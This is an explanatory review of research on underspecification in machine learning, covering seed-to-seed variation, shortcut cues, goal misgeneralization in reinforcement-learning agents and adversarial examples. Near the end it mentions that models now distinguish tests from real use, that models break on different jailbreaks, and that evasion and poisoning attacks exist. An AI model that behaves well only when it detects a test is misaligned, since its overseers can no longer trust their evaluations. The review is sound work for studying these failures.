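D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, 30 times on ImageNet. The stress tests were ImageNet photographs with the most severe level of artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a crowdsourced set of photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

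| Test | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the spread in scores between ResNet-50 runs was about twenty times that on the ordinary test. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of fifty such models should be about 11 points apart. Scores on the ordinary test were little help in predicting which models would score well on damaged images, and a model that did well on one kind of damage did not reliably do well on another. Changes in brightness and the ObjectNet photographs produced much less spread. Using more data and a bigger network reduced the spread on pixelated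 images but not on images with changed contrast.

Test scores can vary between runs because of the particular test images, rather than because some of the models are better. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.149 points. If each run's errors were independent, and the chance of an error on each image equaled the share of all runs that got it wrong, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points, so chance accounts for nearly all of the variation. Jordan estimates the real differences in accuracy between the models at 0.033 points. When he split the test images into two halves, the run that did best on one half was no better than average on the other.

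He then applied the same correction to 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. The genuine standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary test and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same kinds of object. The choice of seed therefore has almost no effect on accuracy for new inputs from the training source, but it makes a real difference once the source changes. Jordan writes that nobody knows why runs differ more when the source changes. At least part of the reason may be that training makes the runs behave similarly only on inputs like the ones it used, as the step-by-step argument at the start suggests.

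### Eyes, skin, kidneys and pronouns

The medical cases in D'Amour and colleagues are less clear-cut than the ImageNet ones, mostly because the samples are small. They fine-tuned a model ten times to detect diabetic eye disease and tested each version on images from a camera type missing from the training data. Results varied more between runs on these images than on the standard test, and a statistical test found a 0.7% chance that sampling alone would produce so large a difference. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated risk and actual frequency of disease) on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

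D'Amour and colleagues compared ten training runs of a skin-condition classifier within each of four groups of patients, divided by skin type. In one group, the runs differed by more than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.03). With four groups, there is about an 11% chance that at least one reaches that level by luck, and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

Their patient-record case shows what the models were relying on. The model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, from the records of 703,782 patients. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the morning and extra samples from patients who worry the staff, so the timing and choice of tests reflect the staff's judgement as well as the state of the kidneys. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three network designs. On the ordinary test, the models scored between 34.6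 and 36.6 on a scale that combines the share of warnings that were correct with the share of cases caught.

D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the times of day in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more from model to model. When two models differed only in their seed, many of each model's decisions changed, but mostly for different patients or at different times than the other's. In a preliminary check, a model trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test, so a model didn't need the time of day to perform well there. D'Amour and colleagues concede that the stress test is imperfect, because kidney function does vary over the day.

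The language experiment used BERT, a network that is pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned for a particular task. The researchers pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test measured how much each model's answers changed with the pronoun's gender, and how strongly those changes correlated with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, a slightly wider range than the 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier work had found between different types of model. The correlation was almost unrelated to accuracy. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, so part of the difference arose during pretraining.

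### One hundred models and a word-overlap cue

The widest spread comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small output layer changed from run to run.

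In MNLI, when the second sentence of a pair uses only words from the first, it usually follows from the first. Answering yes whenever the words overlap is therefore a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data by using a cue unrelated to the intended task. McCoy and colleagues tested for this shortcut with HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which it often gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

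All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. On pairs with subject and object swapped, they scored between 0% and 66%, with an average of 19%. On pairs with an added phrase, such as "the judge behind the manager", they scored between 4% and 76%. Guessing would give 50% on both kinds of pairs. Earlier experiments had found similar variation with artificial data deliberately designed to fit two rules, but MNLI is ordinary text that was not designed that way.

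McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if the pretraining changed too. D'Amour and colleagues tried this with their five pretrained copies of a larger BERT and found systematic differences between the copies on HANS. The HANS score again had almost no relation to the ordinary score (a correlation of 0.07). An engineer who picks the model with the best ordinary score therefore learns almost nothing about whether it relies on word overlap.

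### Comparing medical models, and larger language models

Seed variation also matters to anyone who claims that one method beats another after training each of them once. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification, and 53% of those on segmentation (outlining an organ or a tumour), carried a probability above 5% that the supposedly better method was actually no better. Their calculation took account of the limited number of test patients and ignored the seed. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added it. For segmentation, the squared uncertainty about the difference between methods A and B becomes

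$$SE^2 = SE_{AB}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2,$$

where $SE_{AB}$ comes from the choice of test patients and each $\delta$ is the standard deviation between seeds. More patients shrink the first term and leave the other two as they are. With $\delta$ at one percentage point, a lead of one point has about a 24% chance of being false even with an unlimited number of patients, and the lead has to reach 2.3 points to bring that down to 5%. For test sets of realistic size, Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a method needs a lead of more than 3 points.

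That threshold is probably too strict for large tests. Sanchez and colleagues took their value of $\delta$ from earlier studies with 16 to 188 test cases. On sets that small, much of the variation between seeds may be the coin-toss noise that Jordan describes, which shrinks with more patients. They acknowledge that they may be overestimating false claims on large test sets. They expect the variation to persist within subgroups of patients, which would match what D'Amour and colleagues found with the unfamiliar camera.

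Fewer experiments repeat the training of large language models because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes, fine-tuning a large model several times is expensive and pretraining it several times costs far more. The results so far are mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained small language models from scratch at five sizes, with ten seeds each, and found them largely stable, with some exceptions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data and scored how often they gave harmful answers. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with a billion parameters scored between 0.73 and 0.82 depending on the seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models of about that size. It found that the pretraining run had much more effect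 than the choice of pretraining data on which unsafe requests a model failed to refuse.

The largest model in this group has 35 billion parameters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning it three times with the same recipe to reason in Greek. Changing the random seed affected the scores more than any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried. All three models still reasoned entirely in Greek, with average lengths between 132 and 152 words. Three runs are few, but they illustrate how underspecification can affect one property of a model and not another. The training examples apparently determined the language of the reasoning but left its accuracy partly to chance.

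### When all the runs agree

If models trained repeatedly on the same examples perform differently on a stress test, that is good evidence that the examples don't fully determine which rule a model learns. Similar performance is much weaker evidence that they do, because repeated training samples only the rules that the training procedure tends to find.

Models from repeated training runs can agree closely and all be wrong, as the two-sensor model shows. Suppose it is trained many times from small random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. By the formula in the previous section, $w_1$ then ends close to ½ in every run. When the lidar fails with an obstacle at 40 metres, the models' estimates average 20 metres, half the true distance, with a standard deviation between runs of about 28 centimetres. The correct weights, $(1, 0)$, fit the training data just as well, but a run would reach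 them only if its starting weights differed by 1, which is about 70 times the standard deviation of that difference.

McCoy and colleagues found shared errors of this kind in real models. On passive sentences that break the overlap cue (such as "the senators were helped by the managers", which doesn't imply that the senators helped the managers), no run scored above 4%. Someone who looked only at the spread between runs would conclude that passives posed no problem. On the ordinary test, all 100 models gave the same answer, and it was marked wrong, on 526 of 9,815 pairs, though a few of those labels are doubtful.

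Even when the runs differ, they may cover only some of the possible solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the better and worse of the 100 BERTs lie in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings divided by a ridge of higher error. Another training procedure might reach basins that none of the 100 runs entered. D'Amour and colleagues call reseeding a conservative probe and expect changes to the optimizer, batch size or weight initialization method to reveal many more tied models.

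The stress tests are also limited, because each one covers only a requirement that somebody thought of. To test a model on a new camera, a person first has to decide that the type of camera should not matter, which is a small piece of explicit description. Passing one test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. On the language tests that D'Amour and colleagues tried, scores on different requirements were mostly only weakly related.

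### Why averaging the runs is not enough

If chance picks the rule a model learns, training several models and averaging their outputs makes results steadier. Sanchez and colleagues list a lymph-node classifier whose standard deviation between seeds fell from 2.4 points for single models to 0.5 for groups of models. Averaging the 50 ImageNet models also raised accuracy on the ordinary test, where each model was already good and their errors partly cancelled.

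Averaging models can make their predictions stable without making them correct. The average of the two-sensor models still puts the obstacle at about 20 metres. The BERT models are right on 19% of the swapped sentences on average, so a majority vote can be right on at most 38%, because each sentence it gets right needs at least half of the hundred votes. That is still worse than guessing, while the best single model reached 66%. D'Amour and colleagues also found that the average of all 50 networks never beat the best single network on pixelated photographs, though a large enough average did on milder stress tests.

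Choosing the best model requires a stress test, which provides information that the original examples lacked. D'Amour and colleagues recommend choosing this way over simply averaging all the models, and add that one can do both by averaging only the models that pass the test.

Disagreement between runs can still help identify unfamiliar inputs. Pairs of ResNet-50 models gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. A system that passed an input to a person whenever its models disagreed would therefore catch many unfamiliar inputs, but it would miss the passive sentences, on which nearly all of the hundred models give the same wrong answer.

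## Experiments in which two rules fit the training data

Retraining a model many times may not reveal a wrong rule if every run learns it. Researchers can look for such rules by deliberately arranging the training data so that the intended cue and a second cue always agree, as the radar and lidar did in the two-sensor example, and then testing the model on inputs where the cues conflict. The model's answers indicate which cue it uses.

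### Texture, shape and four tiles

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used existing training data and built only a new test. In ordinary photographs, an object's outline and surface nearly always match, so things shaped like cats have cat fur. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images in which outline and surface conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks trained on ImageNet then sorted the images into 16 categories.

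Participants were told that there was no right answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, and a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

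Networks have little need to learn outlines to classify ImageNet photographs. A network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of an animal, still has the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. With the repainted photographs, the patch network reached only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape in 81% of its decisions on the conflict images. The architecture and labels had not changed, so the preference for texture came at least partly from the fact that texture predicted the labels in the original photographs.

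The labels alone don't make texture the wrong cue, though. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that colour or texture would be the sensible choice for recognising traffic signs or outlining tissue in medical images. Someone who knows what the model is for has to specify which cue it should use.

One experiment uses collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one tile is enough to predict the label. Images of one class show a handwritten 0, a house number 0, a pullover and a car, and images of the other class show a handwritten 1, a house number 1, a coat and a truck. Each of four tests keeps a different tile informative and randomises the other three, so a model that ignores the informative tile scores about 50%.

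| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% |
| Best of eight models made to differ | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| On data where only that tile is informative | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

Standard training produced a model that used a few pixels of the handwritten digit and nothing else. To get the second row, Teney and colleagues trained eight models together on the same collages and penalised them for relying on the same things. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ of a model $f$ at an image $x$ lists how strongly each pixel affects the output. The penalty for two models is

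$$\cos^2\big(\nabla f_1(x), \nabla f_2(x)\big),$$

which is zero when the two lists are at right angles. On its own this was too easy to satisfy, because each model could settle on a different isolated pixel. A second penalty therefore kept the gradients close to the ways in which real images vary, which Teney and colleagues estimated from unlabelled images.

The second row reports whichever of the eight models did best on each test, so choosing the model requires the test answers. The same problem came up with real tissue images, where the task was to recognise tumours in samples from hospitals that supplied no training data. On one set of new hospitals, the standard method reached 68.4% accuracy and the best model found by the new method reached 82.5%. However, accuracy at the old hospitals did not reveal which model was best, and the best model for one set of new hospitals was typically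 not the best for another. Teney and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals, where the models disagree, would be enough to choose.

### Agents that go to the wrong place

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. A correct reward can underspecify the task, just as correct labels can.

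Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. A generator produces the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising one route. In the training levels the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent following the rule "go right" earned the same reward as one following "get the coin".

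In the test levels, the coin lay at a random spot the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Further experiments supported the explanation that the agent was following the rule "go right" over the explanation that it was heading for the wall.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and count dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability. They worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would bump into it anyway. Their agent hit the coin more often than that, so the coin may have influenced its path somewhat. The influence must have been small, because when Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

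Cues other than position can also stand in for the intended one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze. When it was then offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. During training, going to the yellow object and going to the line had always earned the same reward.

The word "goal" can suggest more about an agent than these experiments show. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone. They require that the agent could do the intended task in the new situation, but not that it represents a goal internally or wants anything.

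"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" describes an agent that learned the wrong rule even though nobody had designed its training to cause this. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training, a partner often visited them in the correct order, so the agent could learn the order efficiently by following the partner. At test time, the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving.

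The other case is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before it answered. Gopher then handled one or three unknowns correctly, but given $6 + 2$, it output "What's 6?". The prompt also included a written instruction to give the value once all the variables are known, and $6 + 2$ meets that condition from the start. So the prompt contained both a description and examples of the task, and the model followed a pattern in the examples that the description ruled out. Gopher dates from 2021, and a current model might well not make this mistake.

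### Preferences among 24 objects

Each of these cases involves one agent and one pair of cues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale to find out whether the outcome can be predicted. Their agents see an 8-by-8 maze as an image. In training, the maze contains a target with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the target and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it, and the episode ends after 200 steps.

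Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one target each, for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent on each of eight targets for another 3 million steps, which produced 96 more agents. Another 190 agents trained with a second object in the maze that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298 agents. For the test, they added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

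No reward had ever depended on a choice between two such objects, so the choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young checked by giving each object a score for each agent, so that the chance of choosing $A$ over $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. This high consistency doesn't imply anything like deliberation, because a network that adds up its responses to colour and to shape would also produce consistent scores.

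Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the specific shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on a red diamond preferred red things strongly and diamonds only weakly. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Earlier training also affected later preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross continued to favour blue things and diamonds, though neither was rewarded in the second stage. If the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned the new feature less strongly. For example, training on the red cross produced a much weaker preference for crosses in an agent that had already learned to reach another red object than in an agent that started with the red cross.

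Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model of training. Let $\phi$ be a list that marks an object's features with ones and all other features with zeros. The model gives the object a value $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where $w$ consists of ten numbers that change during training and $S$ is a fixed matrix that determines how strongly training acts on each feature. Training on a target raises its value to a fixed level $1/\tau$ and then stops. Starting from $w_0$, it ends at

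$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^T\phi\rVert^2}\,S^T\phi.$$

The numerator is the value still missing when training starts. If we start from zero and ignore the smaller interactions between features, each of the target's features gets a share of the value proportional to its strength, which is its diagonal entry in $SS^T$. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. Shape therefore accounts for 66% of the value of a red cross but only 44% of the value of a red diamond, where colour accounts for the other 56%. This matches the preferences of the two agents.

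The formula also explains the weaker learning of a new feature. After training on the red diamond, red already supplies 56% of the value required for a red cross. The cross shape gets two thirds of the remaining 44%, or 29% of the total instead of 66%. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animal conditioning, where an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light.

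The model used 57 settings shared by all 298 agents. In 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near ties, it correctly predicted which object an agent reached more often. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.3%. A version given both stages but not their order was correct in 87.1%, so the order made only a small difference overall. Leaving out episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers the main model's figure to 79.0%. All the agents had the same design and moved in one kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained each with a single random seed.

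### Why one rule wins

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarizes earlier research as showing that networks tend to learn easier features when those are enough to classify the training data correctly. "Easier" could mean that a rule is simpler to state or that a cue is simpler to extract from the input, and a feature can be easier in one sense but not the other.

The collage experiment doesn't establish whether the network relies on the handwritten digit because it is the simplest tile, as is often argued, or because it is the tile the network classifies most reliably. In the bottom row of the table, where only one tile is informative, the network reaches 68.6% accuracy with the vehicle and 99.9% with the digit.

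Brown and Young's agents come closer to doing so. "Go to crosses" and "go to diamonds" are equally simple, yet crosses had a much stronger effect on what the agents learned. The two-sensor example shows how this can happen. Suppose the lidar reports distances in half-metres, so its reading is always twice the radar's. "Return the radar reading" and "return half the lidar reading" are still about equally simple, but each step of gradient descent now changes the lidar's weight twice as much as the radar's. If both weights start at zero, training ends at $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 0.4$, and 80% of the output comes from the lidar. If the lidar then fails with an obstacle at 40 metres, the model outputs 8 metres, compared with 20 before the change of units.

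A cue that dominates in one experiment may not dominate in another. ResNet-50 relied more on texture than on shape, the agent in the yellow-line maze relied more on colour than on shape, and most of Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour. The strength of a cue seems to depend on how it appears in the images and on what the network learned before.

A cue that is learned early can also stop others from being learned at all. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. For a classifier trained with the usual logistic loss, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$, where the margin $m$ measures how confidently the model gives the right answer. At the start, $m = 0$ and the factor is 0.5. Once an easy cue has brought the margin to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, so the model learns very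 little from any other cue in the same example. The paper found that when one feature is present in every example of a class and another in only some of them, the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points on a plane. When no straight line separates the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did a different optimizer or several standard methods of regularisation, which are meant to stop networks from fitting their data too closely. Starvation would also explain why the ordinary collage model scored 50% on three of the tiles. A preference for the digit would explain why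 the model relied mostly on it, but not why it learned nothing from the other tiles.

### When the cues sometimes disagree

In real data, two cues rarely agree every single time, and one might expect a few exceptions to be enough to correct the model. In CoinRun that is roughly what happened. Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. With random coins in just 2% of levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and higher shares helped more. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, used 100,000 training levels, of which 2% would be 2,000. (Its own agent kept learning on the test levels without any reward information, and it too came to seek the coin.)

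The effect is striking because the incentive was small. An agent that always runs right and survives still gets the coin on at least 98% of those training levels. Gradient starvation suggests why rare exceptions can still have a large effect, at least in a classifier. If the easy cue gives a margin of 5 on the 98% of examples where the cues agree, it gives −5 on the other 2%, where the factor is 0.993. The exceptions together then have about three times as much influence on the weight updates as all the other examples combined.

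Shah and colleagues broke the correlation differently, by placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. The agent then sought coins anywhere in the level. So the training levels need not cover every coin position the agent will meet.

Other imperfect correlations had worse effects. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful, though never rewarded. When keys were plentiful in the test, the agent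 routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

The hundred BERT models in the previous section had also learned from ordinary text in which word overlap was an imperfect guide, and most still relied on it. No single share of exceptions seems to be enough to prevent this in every case. The share needed depends on the task, how strongly the network responds to each cue, and whether it can memorise the exceptions instead of changing its rule.

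The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix because the researchers knew which cue to vary. Shah and colleagues see the core difficulty as having to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before the system is in use. Many conditions never change during training, and few people would think to list them. In their hypothetical example, a scheduling assistant trained before the pandemic might learn to book restaurants for someone who really wanted to meet friends wherever was convenient. A sentence such as "collect the coin, wherever it is" would separate the two rules in CoinRun without extra levels, but the agent receives only pixels and cannot use it.

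These experiments show that training on correct labels or rewards can produce a model that does the wrong task competently, but they don't measure how often this happens in large systems. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure. Cases in deployed systems are harder to classify because the feedback may have been wrong. For example, InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences, gave advice on shoplifting, but Shah and colleagues could not determine whether it had misgeneralized or whether the people rating its answers had preferred such advice.

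Testing large systems has also become less reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour on a conflict test may not carry over. For a better estimate, Shah and colleagues suggest varying features at test time that stayed fixed throughout training, and counting how many cause a model to pursue the wrong goal.

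## Attacks on models trained from examples

An engineer looking for differences between a learned rule and the intended one has to guess which cue to vary. An attacker needs only one input on which the two rules disagree, and can use a computer to search for it.

A low error rate offers little protection against an attacker. If a model errs on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of revealing any error, and ordinary users will rarely encounter one. But an attacker who finds such an input can submit it repeatedly. The system can't catch the error by comparing the output with the intended rule, because nobody wrote that rule down. Hand-written checks like those in SMIRK catch only outputs that break a stated condition, such as a detected pedestrian in mid-air.

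Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, describes two common kinds of attack. Evasion means altering the inputs to a trained model, and poisoning means planting training data to change the model. To demonstrate evasion, Lohn altered a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. A common image classifier had labelled the original a castle with 85.8% confidence, a good guess given that it had no category for universities. After changes that a person would struggle to notice, the classifier was 99.9% confident that the picture showed a triceratops.

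### Small changes that alter the output

Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. If $x$ is the original image, written as a list of numbers, and $F$ is the model, then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example when

$$\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x).$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is meant to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) instead looks for the smallest $\delta$ that puts the output in a set $T$ of labels the attacker would accept. $T$ may contain one chosen label or every label except the current one.

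The $\ell_\infty$ size of a change is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the $\ell_2$ size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so it is made up of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Common limits are 8/255 (about 0.031) for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.5 spread evenly across the image alters each number by about 0.009.

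Tiny changes to an input can matter because a model adds up many numbers. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and each of 3,072 numbers equals $0.02y$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. One number has the same sign as the label only 53% of the time. The average of all of them has the right sign 99.99% of the time, so a model that uses the average will do very well on a held-out test. If an attacker shifts every number by 8/255 against the label, each shift is only about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, but the expected average moves from $0.02y$ to about $-0.011y$, and the average then has the right sign less than 2% of the time.

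### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real networks rely on patterns of this kind. A feature $f$ is any number computed from the input. They call it useful if the average $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is positive, and they call a useful feature non-robust if that average becomes negative when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each input. In the example above, the average falls from 0.02 to −0.011. Their central experiment used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

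1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. They assigned each training image a wrong class by a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for instance, got the same other class.
3. They altered each image, by an $\ell_2$ size of at most 0.5, so that the classifier output the assigned class. To a person the image looked the same as before.
4. They replaced the correct label with the assigned class. Every label in the new training set therefore looked wrong.
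5. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered images with correct labels.

The new network was right on 43.7% of the test images, where guessing would give 10%. If it had learned only from the visible objects, it would have given every dog the wrong class and scored close to zero. In another version, Ilyas and colleagues assigned the classes at random, so that the visible object predicted nothing, and the network scored 63.3%. A network trained on the original set scored 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, the three scores, in the same order, were 64.4%, 87.9% and 96.6%.

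Only the alteration connected a dog photograph with its new label. If the alterations had just exploited quirks of the first classifier, learning them would not have helped a network classify real photographs, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of the assigned class. The labels never excluded such patterns, so a network could learn to rely on them as readily as on visible cues such as ears.

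*Humanly meaningless* may be slightly too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) agrees that these features are not overfitted noise, and suggests that we miss them because our eyesight is less sharp or we can't grasp patterns spread over a whole image. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and scored well above chance on most of the images tested.

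Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features by building a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist attack. Ordinary training on this set produced a much more robust classifier. A set built the same way from an ordinary network's features produced an accurate classifier with almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

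The same account explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data learn similar features. Separately trained networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. This is evidence against an alternative considered in the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, that adversarial examples are like bugs in a hastily written program that has passed its tests. Such bugs should differ from program to program. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples.

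### Replies and rival explanations

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper, with responses in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*. One reply, Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), concerned the version with random classes. Altering a picture towards "cat" may make it very slightly more cat-like in ways a person could in principle see, and a network could learn from these faint cues. Goh calculated that they could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had designed the version with fixed wrong classes to rule this out. In that version, the visible cues point firmly to the wrong class, so a network that follows them does worse on the test.

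Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations aren't necessary. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% on the ordinary test. In another experiment, a network trained on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled as digits could read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels leak information about the model that produced them, so the new network partly copies the old one, a process known as distillation.

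Engstrom and colleagues accept that copying occurs but say that the new network copies the first one's useful features. A half-trained network may label a horse on grass a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and that association does help it recognize real frogs. They add that copying alone can't explain the result, because Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced altered images that also agreed with the first network's outputs but taught a new network almost nothing useful.

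Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled the network they were made for 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while standard adversarial examples fooled it 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his examples, the new network scored 2.5% on correctly labelled test images. It had learned to give the visible objects their assigned wrong classes, which it did 75.9% of the time. His runs with standard adversarial examples gave less clear-cut results than the original experiment. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the new network followed the hidden patterns slightly more often than the visible objects (33.2% against 27.3%), but under an $\ell_\infty$ limit it followed the visible objects more often (40.4% against 23.7%).

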